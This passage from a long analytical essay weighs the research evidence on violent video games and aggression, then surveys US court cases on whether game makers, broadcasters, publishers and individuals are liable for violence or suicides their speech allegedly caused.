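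Researchers who think the effect matters reply that variance explained is a misleading guide to its importance. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*, an early statement of their case, compares the effect of violent media with that of aspirin on heart attacks. In the best-known trial of aspirin, on American doctors in the 1980s, the correlation between taking the drug and avoiding a heart attack was about 0.03, yet those who took it had over 40 per cent fewer heart attacks.

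A small shift in the average can have a larger effect at the extremes. Suppose 10 in 1,000 adolescents are aggressive enough to get into serious trouble, aggression follows a bell curve, and an increase of one standard deviation in violent play moves the whole curve upwards.

| Estimate | Coefficient | Variation explained | Adolescents in serious trouble, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0 | 0% | 10.0 |
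| Drummond and colleagues, ten best studies | 0.012 | 0.01% | 10.3 |
| Drummond and colleagues, all studies | 0.059 | 0.35% | 11.7 |
| Prescott and colleagues, all controls | 0.078 | 0.61% | 12.3 |

On the highest estimate, a million heavy players would include 2,300 more adolescents in serious trouble, an increase of 23 per cent. That would be a public health problem, but it would not help an individual claimant much, because the game would account for only 2,300 of the 12,300 cases, or 19 per cent. On the lowest estimate, there would be about 300 more cases per million, and the true number could easily be zero.

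Critics mainly reply that the aspirin trial gave half the doctors a placebo and counted heart attacks, whereas much of the research on games asks teenagers to describe both their games and their behaviour. Someone who exaggerates one answer may exaggerate the other, which is enough to produce a small correlation. Drummond and colleagues add that in large samples almost everything correlates slightly with everything else, and that the same kind of evidence could be used to argue for restricting potatoes. They decided beforehand to treat correlations below 0.1 as too small to be meaningful. They admit that this threshold is arguable, and one reviewer wanted it at about 0.04 and another at about 0.2.

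The critics have the stronger case about the size of the effect. An effect of 0.2 no longer looks plausible, but the evidence can't distinguish a coefficient of 0.03 from zero. The table's figures also rest on the assumption that games affect the most aggressive adolescents as much as everyone else, which the studies don't establish.

Dartmouth's *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018) described those who dispute the effect of violent games on aggression as "a vocal minority". But the two sides disagree less about serious violence than their language suggests. Those who believe in the effect describe violent games as one risk factor among many, and do not think that a game alone turns a healthy child into a killer. *Influence of Media Violence on Youth* accepts that extreme violence is so rare that estimating any increase in its risk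 would take much larger studies. Finding violent games in a young killer's bedroom is also weak evidence that they contributed, because Przybylski and Weinstein found that 68 per cent of British boys aged 14 and 15 had played one in the past month.

### Studies that left less room for choice

Przybylski and Weinstein's study was a registered report, which means that before anyone collected the data, a journal reviewed the plan and agreed to publish the results even if they were dull. The researchers therefore couldn't pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

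Researchers surveyed 1,004 adolescents and a parent or other carer of each. The adolescents listed the three games they had played most and how long they spent on them. Someone who did not know the purpose of the study looked up whether the European ratings board had labelled each game violent. The carers, who answered separately, rated the adolescents on behaviour such as fighting and bullying. Playing violent games had a correlation of 0.08 with aggressive behaviour before adjustment. After adjustment for gender and for how aggressive the adolescents said they were in general, it was 0.01, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.10.

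This is good evidence against an effect of 0.2, but the interval includes Prescott's estimate of 0.078. The adjustment may also have removed some of any real effect. If years of violent games had made some adolescents more aggressive in general, the analysis would have attributed that harm to their character.

Long experiments avoid the problem, but few exist. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) pointed out that one published as "a long-term experimental study" lasted three days. Kühn and colleagues ran theirs for two months. They randomly assigned 90 adults who rarely or never played video games to three groups. One group played *Grand Theft Auto V*, a game that rewards crime and violence, another played *The Sims 3*, a peaceful simulation of domestic life, and the third played nothing. The 25 people who completed the study in the *Grand Theft Auto V* group played for 35 hours on average.

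Kühn and colleagues tested everyone before the two-month experiment, just after it, and again two months later. They made four comparisons on each of 52 measures of aggression, empathy, mood and other qualities, for a total of 208 statistical tests. Chance alone should have produced about 10 significant results. They found eight, only three of which were in the direction of harm.

Kühn and colleagues calculated that any single test could have detected an effect as small as r = 0.16, which seems optimistic. With about 25 people in each group, a rough calculation suggests that a test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 of a standard deviation or more, or r = 0.28. The lack of any pattern across so many measures is more convincing than any single null result. But the trial excluded children and people with psychological problems, the groups critics of violent games worry about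 most.

More recent work has looked at habitual players. In *Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect*, Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues (2022) found no detectable change in aggressive feelings. On the other side, *The contagious impact of playing violent video games on aggression* makes the fair point that some studies are bound to miss the effect if it is modest.

### Crime after popular games go on sale

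Economists have instead asked whether violence rises when a popular violent game comes out. Millions of people start playing in the same few weeks, for reasons that have little to do with local crime.

In a 2016 paper, Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward compared weekly sales of violent games in the United States with weekly crime reports. They found no increase in crime and some indication of a fall. In 2015, the psychologist Patrick Markey and two colleagues found that serious assaults tended to fall in months when game sales were high, and homicides in the months after popular violent games were released. In a 2021 study of American boys, Suziedelyte found no rise in violence against other people after new violent games came out, although parents reported more damage to property.

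These results make it very unlikely that violent games cause a wave of serious violence, but they don't rule out an effect on some players' tempers. A young man who spends Saturday night playing at home is not in a bar or on the street, so a game could make him slightly more aggressive and still reduce the number of assaults. Crime figures measure the sum of these two effects. A legislator needs to know that sum, but a family can't learn from it what a game did to one player.

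### The American Psychological Association and a retracted paper

In 2005 the American Psychological Association, the main US professional body for psychologists, adopted a resolution linking violent games to aggressive behaviour and calling for less violence in games marketed to children. In 2015, after a new review, it reaffirmed the link with aggression but said there was too little research to connect the games with criminal violence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Violent Video Games and Aggression* recounts that in 2020 Ferguson and colleagues reanalysed the evidence behind the 2015 review and concluded that it did not support even the link with aggression.

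The APA revised its resolution the same year. It still reported what it called a small, reliable association between violent games and outcomes such as yelling and pushing, but warned that there was insufficient evidence of a causal link with violence. Its position on mild aggression had changed much less than its position on whether the public should fear violence. The APA's own division for media psychology had already gone further by advising against blaming games for violence, and a paper from Australian Classification, a government body, reports little to no meaningful effect on real-world aggression. The US Supreme Court had found in 2011 that the research was too weak to justify restricting sales to minors.

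The field also had to correct its published record. In 2012 Whitaker and Bushman reported that playing a shooting game with a pistol-shaped controller improved people's aim with a realistic gun. Markey and Elson, both sceptical of such claims, noticed inconsistencies in the data, and the journal retracted the paper in 2017 because the original records were no longer available to resolve them. One retraction is weak evidence about a hundred other experiments, but peer reviewers had missed the problem, and it was discovered only because critics with a motive to look had obtained the data. Most older studies never had their data checked in this way.

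### Playing compared with watching

Critics often argue that violent video games must be worse than violent films because the player pulls the trigger and the game rewards it. Nearly all the experiments compare one game with another, so they can't test this claim. A test would have to show the same violence to people who control it and people who only watch.

Polman, Orobio de Castro and van Aken compared playing a violent game with watching one in a 2008 study of 57 Dutch children aged 10 to 13. Some played a violent game, some watched the same game, and others played a non-violent one. The children then had a free play session at school, and the researchers asked them which classmates had behaved aggressively. Boys who had played the violent game were more aggressive than boys who had only watched it. There was no such difference among girls.

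The measure was more realistic than a blast of noise, but the three conditions, split by sex, averaged only nine or ten children per group, and one playground quarrel could involve several of them. Players are also busier and more easily frustrated than spectators, so even a clear difference between the two would not show that taking part in the violence caused it. The study is a reason to take interactivity seriously, but it is weak evidence that interactivity makes violent media more harmful.

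Hilgard's experiment also provides little evidence about adaptive media. Hilgard made sure that all players in the same condition got the same game, which is good experimental practice but removes the variation that would matter in an adaptive product.

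## Violent video games in the courts

Families of murder victims began suing game makers in the late 1990s. Judges dismissed most of these suits before anyone presented the research on aggression, so its quality hardly mattered. Legislators who tried to keep violent games away from children also lost in court, but the quality of the research mattered in those cases because a government that restricts speech has to justify the restriction with evidence.

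### The Paducah shooting

On 1 December 1997 a 14-year-old boy opened fire in the lobby of Heath High School in Paducah, Kentucky, killing three girls and wounding five other students. Investigators found that he regularly played *Doom*, *Quake*, *Resident Evil* and similar games. He also owned a video of *The Basketball Diaries*, a film in which a student dreams of killing his teacher and classmates, and he had visited pornographic websites. The girls' parents sued the companies behind the games, the film and the sites. They said the material had desensitised the boy to violence, that the companies had been careless in distributing it to young people, and that its violent content was a product defect.

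The companies asked the court to dismiss the suit at the outset. On such a motion, judges must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so the Sixth Circuit had to assume that the boy would not have killed anyone if he had not regularly consumed violent media. The parents still lost, for reasons Judge Boggs (2002) explained in *James v. Meow Media, Inc*.

In Kentucky the duty of care covers only foreseeable harm. Boggs thought the boy's reaction was "simply too idiosyncratic" for the companies to have anticipated, since millions of people shoot characters on a screen and at most a handful go on to shoot people in a classroom. Kentucky's decisions about bars supported this view. Injured people can sue a bar that kept serving a drunk customer if he then crashes his car, because drunk people often do, but not if he shoots another customer.

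Boggs admitted that this conclusion might look like "little more than an assertion". Experts could plausibly explain how an unstable child might react to *Doom*, and he conceded that it was "not utter craziness" to predict that such a child existed. Suppose, for illustration, that one player in a million will commit a school shooting. A game maker can then be almost certain that any particular customer won't. But if it has 5 million customers, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000, or 99.3 per cent. So whether a shooting seems predictable depends on whether the court considers one customer or all of them. Even the 99.3 per cent figure doesn't show that the maker should expect its game to cause a shooting, because some of the shooters might have killed someone anyway.

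Kentucky's courts had given no figure for how unlikely a harm must be before there is no duty to guard against it. They had conceded that deciding whether a duty exists is "essentially a policy determination", and Judge Boggs treated the question as one of policy.

He also criticised his own court's reasoning in *Watters*, the Dungeons & Dragons case. He pointed out that excusing TSR from checking each player's mental condition came close to saying that the checks would cost too much. Cost is relevant to whether a company was careless, but foreseeability depends on how likely the harm was. The difference matters because checks can become cheap while the harm stays rare. If *Watters* depended on cost, it would be less help to a company that already knows a good deal about its customers' state of mind.

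One policy against the parents' claim was that people may generally assume others will not commit crimes. The threat of punishment deters most people, and making a company pay for a murder would suggest that the murderer was not wholly responsible. Courts make exceptions, such as when the defendant has the victim in custody or has given a child a gun or blasting caps. But in every case Boggs could find where a defendant was liable for creating a high risk of someone else's crime, the defendant knew about that particular person's tendencies, whereas the game makers did not know the boy existed.

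The other policy was free speech. The Sixth Circuit again avoided deciding the constitutional question, but Boggs thought the claim would fail the incitement test because the companies had not intended any violence and the parents themselves argued that the boy had changed gradually, over years of exposure. Boggs also objected to using juries to protect children from speech. Judges can read a law that restricts what children may see and decide whether it goes further than necessary. But a jury that finds a company negligent doesn't have to say which precaution the company should have taken, so judges would have nothing definite to review. He concluded that any such restrictions should come from legislators and regulators first.

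The trial judge had also ruled that the boy's crime was a superseding cause, which Boggs thought was probably right but did not need to decide. The product claim failed for the same reason as in *Watters*. Boggs wrote that the law would treat a video cassette as a defective product if it exploded and injured someone, but these parents were complaining about the ideas and images on the cassette.

He left open the question of features that don't communicate very much, such as the way the player controls the game, and noted that the parents had not complained about any of them.

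### Columbine and later shootings

After two students murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, relatives of the victims sued 22 entertainment companies for $5 billion. Their complaint in *Sanders v. Acclaim Entertainment* closely followed the Paducah one and alleged that games had trained the killers to point and shoot a gun. A federal judge dismissed it in 2002 because the companies owed the victims no duty of care. According to Li's *Unbaking the Adolescent Cake*, the families settled for $2.855 million with the killers' parents and three people who had supplied weapons. The settlement wasn't a ruling on liability, but these defendants had either known the killers or helped to arm them.

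Li also describes school shootings in 1974, 1985 and 1988, years before *Doom* came out. They show that such attacks can happen without violent video games, but games could still contribute to some.

In *Wilson v. Midway Games*, a mother sued the maker of the fighting game *Mortal Kombat* after a friend killed her son. She tried to avoid the free speech defence by blaming the game's interactivity, but a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the case in 2002. *Strickland v. Sony* concerned an Alabama teenager who had played *Grand Theft Auto* and who killed two police officers and a dispatcher in 2003. The case survived an early motion to dismiss, but the companies won in 2009 without a trial.

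### Is all literature interactive?

In 2000 Indianapolis passed an ordinance that barred children from playing graphically violent arcade games without a parent or guardian present. The city argued such games made young players violent. Posner (2001) rejected the ordinance for the Seventh Circuit in *American Amusement Machine Association v. Kendrick*, and judges have quoted his answer on interactivity ever since.

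Posner thought it was a mistake to single games out as interactive. "All literature" is interactive, he wrote, and the better it is, the more interactive, because readers identify with the characters, judge them and quarrel with them. He said readers' protests led Dickens to give *Great Expectations* a happy ending.

This confuses a reader's response to a book with a game's response to its player. A novel can affect its reader deeply, but the reader's feelings don't change the next page, whereas what happens next in a game depends on what the player has just done. The story about Dickens doesn't support the argument either, because he changed the ending before publication, at the urging of his friend, the novelist Edward Bulwer-Lytton, and the public all read the same new ending.

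Posner's argument about the evidence was better. The city relied mainly on two studies by Craig Anderson and Karen Dill, who found that violent games made young people more aggressive in attitude and behaviour. Posner replied that they had not found that a game had ever caused anyone to commit a violent act, and that the games they used might not resemble those in Indianapolis arcades. Nothing in the studies suggested that the effect came from the interactivity rather than the violent images. He accepted that pressing a button might produce "an even deeper surge of aggressive joy" than watching a film, but nobody had evidence that it did.

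### The California law

In 2005, California passed a law banning the sale or rental of certain violent games to anyone under 18, with a fine of up to $1,000. The law covered games in which the player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being. To be covered, a game also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", violate community standards for what is suitable for them, and lack serious value for them. Parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles could still buy the games for a child.

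The industry sued before the law took effect, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Seven of the nine justices voted to strike the law down, but only five agreed on the main reason.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for those five, held that video games are speech because, like books and films, they convey ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and also through features of their own, such as the player's interaction with the virtual world. The Constitution leaves a few traditional categories of speech unprotected, including obscenity and incitement. California had borrowed much of its statute's wording from obscenity law, but obscenity covers only sexual material, and Scalia found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He pointed out that in the Grimms' version of Snow White, the wicked queen has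 to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies.

The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in American free speech law. California had to identify an actual problem, show a compelling interest in solving it, and show that solving it required restricting speech. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators could make a reasonable prediction from conflicting studies. Scalia replied that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

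Scalia found the studies unimpressive. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". Anderson, on whose work California mainly relied, had testified in a similar case that games had about the same effect as television violence. He had also admitted that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons, from a *Sonic the Hedgehog* game rated suitable for everyone, and even from a picture of a gun. If the effects were the same, California had no good reason to restrict games but not cartoons, and Scalia thought this mismatch alone was enough to defeat the law.

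He was wrong, though, to say that the research showed at best "some correlation". His example was children making louder noises just after playing a violent game, but that result usually comes from randomised experiments, which do test causation. The better objection is that making a louder noise is very different from the harm that worried the legislature.

Scalia also doubted that parents needed the law, because the industry already rated its games by age. Li traces the ratings to a threat from Congress, a 1994 Senate bill to create a federal ratings commission. The industry set up its own board that September. In 2004, government testers found that 69 per cent of unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds could buy a game rated for players aged 17 and over. By 2009 about 20 per cent of those under 17 could, which Scalia compared with the 18 per cent of retailers who sold alcohol to under-age customers.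 Public alarm had therefore led to a fairly effective restriction before anyone had proved harm, and without needing a court's approval.

### Alito's warning and the two dissents

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, voted against the law only because it was too vague. He thought people broadly agree about which sexual material is unsuitable for children but have no comparable standard for when an interest in violence becomes "deviant". He would have let California try again with a clearer law.

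Alito was much less sure than Scalia that games were harmless or familiar. He warned judges not to "jump to the conclusion" that a new technology is fundamentally the same as an older one. He asked readers to compare reading the scene in *Crime and Punishment* in which Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker with playing it in a three-dimensional game. The player would control a character with the player's own face, decide whether to strike, and then make the movement himself.

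Scalia answered that children's books had let readers choose the plot since at least 1969, when *The Adventures of You: Sugarcane Island* gave them a page to turn to for each decision. He added that taking part in the violence was "more a matter of degree than of kind", since, as Posner had said, good literature draws the reader in too. Alito replied that a printed book can offer only a few paths, and that the game developers' association, which sided with the industry, had called games "far more concretely interactive" than books.

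Justices Alito and Scalia were partly answering different questions. Alito asked whether playing a violent game might affect a child differently from reading, while Scalia mainly cared whether the difference removed constitutional protection. In a footnote, Scalia accepted that playing a violent game "of course" differs in kind from reading, but said that it is still a form of expression. He could be right about that even if Alito was right about the psychological effects.

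Alito mostly expected games to become more realistic, with sharper pictures, motion controls and vests that let players feel what happens to a character. Neither he nor Scalia discussed games that learn about the individual player. The branching storybook that Scalia compared games to offers every reader the same set of pages.

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the generation that wrote the First Amendment gave parents absolute authority over their children, and so would not have recognised any right to speak to a child without going through the parents. On this view, California needed no evidence about aggression. Scalia replied that a state could then make it a crime to admit a teenager to a political rally without a parent's written consent.

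Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent depended on the evidence. He accepted strict scrutiny but thought the law passed it, since it stopped children only from buying extremely violent games without a parent's help. He argued that games teach by repetition and reward, which is why the armed forces train soldiers with them. He compiled lists of studies on both sides with help from the Supreme Court's library. He said that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to decide which side was right, so he would defer to the legislature and to the medical and psychological associations that had warned about games. He also found it absurd that a state could stop a 13-year-old from buying a magazine with a picture of a naked woman, but not a game in which the player tortures and kills a woman.

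Later research has supported the majority's view of the facts. Breyer relied partly on Anderson's 2010 meta-analysis and the American Psychological Association's 2005 resolution. If the Court had deferred to the experts, it would have upheld a restriction based on evidence that looks much weaker now.

But Alito reasonably feared that the majority's test demanded evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable". Researchers can't ethically run an experiment that they expect to produce serious violence, so a court can dismiss the existing experiments as trivial and the surveys as mere correlation, even if the medium is dangerous. Boggs had told the Paducah parents that protecting children from speech was a job for legislators, but after *Brown* legislators needed a kind of proof that may not exist.

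### The Uvalde families and *Call of Duty*

In May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Two years later families of the victims sued Activision, the maker of the *Call of Duty* combat games, and Meta, which owns Instagram. They said the gunman had started playing *Call of Duty* in 2019, learned of the rifle maker Daniel Defense through the game, and then seen the company's aggressive posts on Instagram.

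Fortune's *Families of slain Uvalde victims sue Meta, 'Call of Duty' maker* (2024) reported the families' complaint that the game's weapons were authentic. The industry replied that people in many other countries play as much but have far less gun violence. This is a strong answer to the claim that games alone produce massacres, but a weaker one to these families, because a game that makes a real rifle attractive would do the most harm in a country where a young man can easily buy one.

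The families also tried to avoid the ruling in *Brown* by arguing that the game was partly commercial speech that promoted a real rifle, since American law protects advertising less than art. Activision answered that the game did not depict the rifle, according to the Daily Journal's *Activision denies Uvalde shooting link to 'Call of Duty' game* (2025). It also relied on the First Amendment at a hearing in July 2025, according to Dalton's Associated Press report, *First amendment vs. first-person shooter* (2025).

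That September, Judge William Highberger of the Los Angeles Superior Court refused to dismiss the claim against Activision under California's anti-SLAPP law, the statute on protected speech that Netflix had used successfully. He dismissed the case against Meta, writing that liability would expose anyone who creates or distributes content to "limitless liability" for violence anywhere in the world. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that defended Meta, quotes his finding that any link between Meta's conduct and the deaths was so remote as to be "only negligible or theoretical".

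In December 2025, the judge declined the families' request to reconsider. He said he had "assumed the worst" about the defendants' behaviour and the families had shown Meta to be "opportunistic and quite probably cynical", MyNewsLA reported. But he thought their real disagreement was with existing law, and he advised them to ask the appeal courts to change it. The families filed a notice of appeal concerning Meta in January 2026, according to MyNewsLA (2026).

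Later that month Highberger dismissed Activision too, because the families had failed to allege "legally cognizable causation and duty". Nobody appeared for them at the hearing. As in the Paducah case, the game maker won on ordinary negligence law, and no court examined whether the game had influenced the killer.

### From violent content to addictive design

In their last filings against Activision, the families also argued that the company aimed its marketing at adolescent boys, whose brains were vulnerable to "Call of Duty's addictive dopamine reward system", MyNewsLA reported. Addiction was a supporting argument in their case, but other claimants have based their whole complaint on it.

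Craig Smallwood, a Hawaii man, said he had played the online game *Lineage II* for about 20,000 hours over five years and could no longer function normally. He sued its maker, NCsoft, for failing to warn him that it was addictive. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed several of his claims but let those for negligence and gross negligence go ahead, without deciding whether the game had harmed him. The Paducah and Columbine families' lawsuits had not got that far.

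Since 2023, families in several states have sued the makers of *Fortnite*, *Roblox*, *Call of Duty* and other games, alleging that the companies designed them to keep children playing and spending. The complaints concern features such as random prizes, rewards for returning every day and offers that soon expire. In June 2024, a panel of federal judges refused to combine the federal suits for pretrial work because the cases involved different games, companies and injuries.

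A design claim avoids several obstacles that defeated the Paducah parents. The injured person is usually the player, so no killer's act comes between the company's conduct and the harm. A maker that tries to keep people playing can hardly claim that it could not foresee long hours of play, though it may not foresee that a particular child will stop sleeping or going to school. A timer or a random prize system also looks more like part of a product than an idea does. Such features are close to those that Boggs said the Paducah parents had not challenged.

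The companies can respond by citing *Brown*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court counted the player's interaction with the virtual world among the things that make a game speech. A court therefore may not be able to treat that interaction as a mere mechanism. A prize also works only if the player wants it, often because of the story or the characters. One way to separate complaints about the mechanism from complaints about the content is to imagine replacing the content. If a game gave out fruit instead of weapons on the same random schedule, and players still couldn't stop, the complaint would be about the schedule. The Paducah parents' claim was about content, since it would no longer apply if the game replaced its zombies with fruit.

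Self-selection is still a problem, but plaintiffs who sue over a game's design may be able to get better evidence than was available in the older cases. Online game companies often test a feature by giving it to a random group of players and comparing how long they and the other players keep playing. The companies' records could show whether a reward system lengthens play, and perhaps for which players, but plaintiffs would still have to show that the extra hours did harm.

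## When speakers were held responsible for another person's act

Courts have been more willing to hold a speaker responsible when the speaker had urged someone to do something dangerous or knew of the person who did it, or when a professional had a duty to look after the person concerned. Most of the publishers and game makers that families sued had not urged anyone to do anything dangerous and had never heard of the person who did it.

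### A contest, an advertisement and a manual

In July 1970 the radio station KHJ, which had 48 per cent of the teenage audience in the Los Angeles area, sent a disc jockey around the city in a conspicuous red car. The station kept announcing where he was heading, and the first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two teenagers arrived too late at one stop and separately decided to follow him to the next. They competed for position at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. A jury awarded the driver's family $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers.

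In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975), the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the verdict. The station had argued that nobody had been hurt in the contest before, but the judges replied that, by this reasoning, the first victim of any danger could never win damages. They also noted that the disc jockey had seen cars following him from stop to stop. They held that the station could not blame the teenagers' recklessness, because that was exactly the danger its broadcasts had created. They also rejected its free speech defence, writing that the First Amendment "does not sanction the infliction of physical injury merely because achieved ...".

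The station feared that shops would be liable next when customers rushed to a sale. The court answered that scarcity causes the rush to a sale as a by-product, while KHJ had deliberately created a race on public streets and urged listeners on as they drove. A safer contest could have entertained them just as well. A novelist or game designer can rarely make such a change as easily, because removing the dangerous part may mean removing part of the story.

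*Soldier of Fortune*, a magazine about mercenaries, lost a case over a short advertisement it ran in 1985. The advertisement, headed "Gun for hire", was from a "professional mercenary" who offered bodyguard work and "other special skills" and said he would consider all jobs. He testified that he had wanted only lawful work, but most of the 30 to 40 people who called him each week wanted him to commit a crime. One caller was plotting to kill his business partner, Richard Braun. A gunman shot Braun dead outside his home and wounded his 16-year-old son.

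Braun's sons won $12.4 million, which the trial judge cut to $4.4 million. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the reduced award in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (1992). The jury had heard that police twice contacted the magazine's staff about crimes linked to earlier advertisements, though the staff denied knowing of any connection. But the trial judge had told the jurors that the magazine had no duty to investigate its advertisers, and that they could find against it only if the advertisement's wording itself would have alerted a reasonable publisher to a clear danger of violent crime.

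That limit distinguished the case from *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune*, which the magazine had won three years earlier. In *Eimann*, a man had hired a killer through an advertisement in which former Marines offered to do "high-risk assignments". The Fifth Circuit threw out a $9.4 million verdict because the wording was ambiguous and a magazine required to refuse every ambiguous advertisement would turn away a lot of lawful business.

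In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune*, Tatro (1993) explains that the Eleventh Circuit considered a defendant careless if the burden of a precaution was less than the probability of harm multiplied by its gravity. The jury valued Richard Braun's life at $2 million. If one in 1,000 advertisements as blunt as the one in this case led to a murder, the expected harm from printing one would be $2,000, probably more than the magazine would lose by refusing it. If only one in 100,000 vaguer advertisements led to a murder, the expected harm from each would be $20, and refusing them all would be hard to justify.

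Tatro thought the decision would still frighten publishers into rejecting harmless advertisements that a jury might misread. The worry is reasonable, because the jury held the magazine liable even though the manager who accepted the advertisement testified that she had taken "Gun for hire" to mean a bodyguard.

The third case concerned a manual for contract killers. In 1993 a hired killer murdered a woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The woman's former husband had hired him in order to get the $2 million that the boy had received in a legal settlement. The killer had bought the manual and followed many of its instructions. Its publisher, Paladin, wanted the judge to rule on free speech alone, so it conceded that it had intended to attract and assist criminals, had known they would use the book to plan murders, and had assisted this killer. It argued that the First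 Amendment protected it anyway.

The trial judge ruled for Paladin, finding that the book taught murder but did not incite it. The US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). It held that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for breaking the law in the abstract, but not people who deliberately give criminals detailed practical help. For instance, courts had already upheld convictions of people who coached others in tax fraud, even when they used only words. The Fourth Circuit sent the case back for trial, but the two sides settled in 1999, so no jury decided whether Paladin was liable.

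Broadcasters and newspapers had warned the court that they would face a lawsuit whenever someone copied a crime from a film or a news report. The judges answered that the makers of such works don't intend anyone to commit the crime, and that there would almost never be evidence that they did. They also thought the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresaw, or even knew, that some readers could misuse its information. *Hustler* had a much stronger defense than Paladin because it had printed repeated warnings against the practice it described. Paladin's concessions may not have been essential, though, because the judges said a jury could have inferred its intent from the book itself, whose stated purpose was to teach murder and which encouraged the reader wherever he might hesitate.

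### Why Massachusetts punished pressure and Minnesota did not

Michelle Carter was 17 when her boyfriend, aged 18, died by suicide in 2014. They rarely met but were constantly in touch by text and phone, and often discussed his poor mental health and earlier suicide attempts. At first she urged him to get professional help and suggested that he join her at a hospital where she was going for treatment. Later she helped him plan his death, scolded him for delaying, and made him promise to go through with it. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, which in Massachusetts includes causing a death by reckless conduct. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Michelle Carter* (2019).

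The trial judge found that Carter's messages over the last two weeks were reckless but did not cause the death, because the young man was still making his own decisions. On the final evening he broke off the attempt, as he had done before. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to continue and then did nothing to get help. In the judge's view, that instruction overpowered the will of someone she knew to be ill, frightened and undecided.

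Nobody recorded the call, so the finding relied heavily on a message Carter sent to a friend two months later, saying she had told him to go back. Her lawyers called this uncorroborated, but the court thought the telephone records and earlier messages supported it well enough. The judges admitted that causation in a suicide is "an incredibly complex inquiry", and it is fair to doubt whether anyone can separate the effect of one instruction from that of a long illness. But the prosecution had what appeared to be the couple's entire text history, which showed how he had responded to her over many months, whereas a family suing a newspaper would have to rely on averages.

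Carter also claimed that the conviction violated her right to free speech. The court replied that the First Amendment does not protect speech integral to a crime. It stressed that she had done more than encourage her boyfriend, and that the ruling did not apply to general discussion of suicide or to end-of-life conversations with terminally ill adults.

Five years earlier, the Minnesota Supreme Court had given more protection to such speech in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel was a former nurse who, according to the authorities, looked for vulnerable people online and pretended to be someone else. Two people he had corresponded with, a British man and a Canadian woman, died by suicide. Minnesota made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. The court struck down the bans on advising and encouraging but upheld the ban on assisting. A dissenting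 judge would have protected even assistance if it consisted only of speech, according to Justia's *Minnesota Court Rules First Amendment Protects Encouraging Suicide* (2014).

Speech can still count as assisting suicide in Minnesota. The case-summary site Midpage describes the remaining ban as covering words that give a particular person what they need to act. In 2015 an appeal court applied that rule to the two deaths, upholding Melchert-Dinkel's conviction for assisting the man's suicide but overturning his conviction for attempting to assist the woman's. The court treated the two cases differently because he had given the man detailed instructions but had given the woman no specific ones, according to the Associated Press report *Appeals Court Splits In Minnesota Assisted Suicide Case*.

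The Minnesota and Massachusetts courts reached different results partly because they applied different kinds of law. Minnesota's statute explicitly prohibited advice and encouragement, so it restricted speech directly, and a prosecutor didn't have to show that the encouragement had made any difference. The Massachusetts law of manslaughter doesn't mention speech but requires proof that the defendant caused the death.

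The exception for speech that is integral to a crime also worked differently in the two states. Suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, so encouraging it was not integral to a crime. In Massachusetts the relevant crime was Carter's own manslaughter. This is somewhat circular, because she committed the manslaughter by speaking, and the speech then lost its protection because it was part of the manslaughter. The Massachusetts court answered that it was punishing her for recklessly causing a death, not for her words alone.

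If the two defendants had been tried in each other's states, the results might have been different. Minnesota might have treated Carter's final instruction as protected encouragement, though her help with planning could have counted as assistance. Massachusetts prosecutors would have had to prove that Melchert-Dinkel, writing from another continent, had overpowered the will of a man he had met online. Giving the man information might not have been enough.

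### Duties to protect another person

*Weirum* also distinguished between creating a danger and failing to rescue someone from it. Anyone who creates a danger must take ordinary care, even towards strangers, but a person who merely fails to help is usually liable only if they have a special relationship with someone involved.

The best-known example of such a relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a psychologist at a university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her about two months later. The Supreme Court of California held that if a therapist realises, or by the standards of the profession should realise, that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone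 else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim or telling the police.

The therapist's duty in *Tarasoff* arose from his relationship with the patient and what he had learned through it, even though he had not encouraged the killing. A dissenting judge feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists who might report them. Psychiatrists also objected that they could not reliably predict violence. If, for example, 5 in every 1,000 patients were dangerous and a therapist judged 90 per cent of both dangerous and harmless patients correctly, the therapist would identify four or five dangerous patients but wrongly suspect about 100 harmless ones. About 96 per cent of the warnings would then be false alarms. The majority replied that therapists need only use ordinary professional skill, and that in this case the therapist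 had predicted the violence correctly.

California courts then limited the duty. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), an appeal court declined to require psychiatrists to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, although it accepted that they must take proper care of the patient. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. The pastors knew he had attempted suicide, but they were not therapists and he was not in their custody. Jails and psychiatric hospitals have a clearer duty because they control where people are and what they can reach.

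### The retreat from the suicide rule

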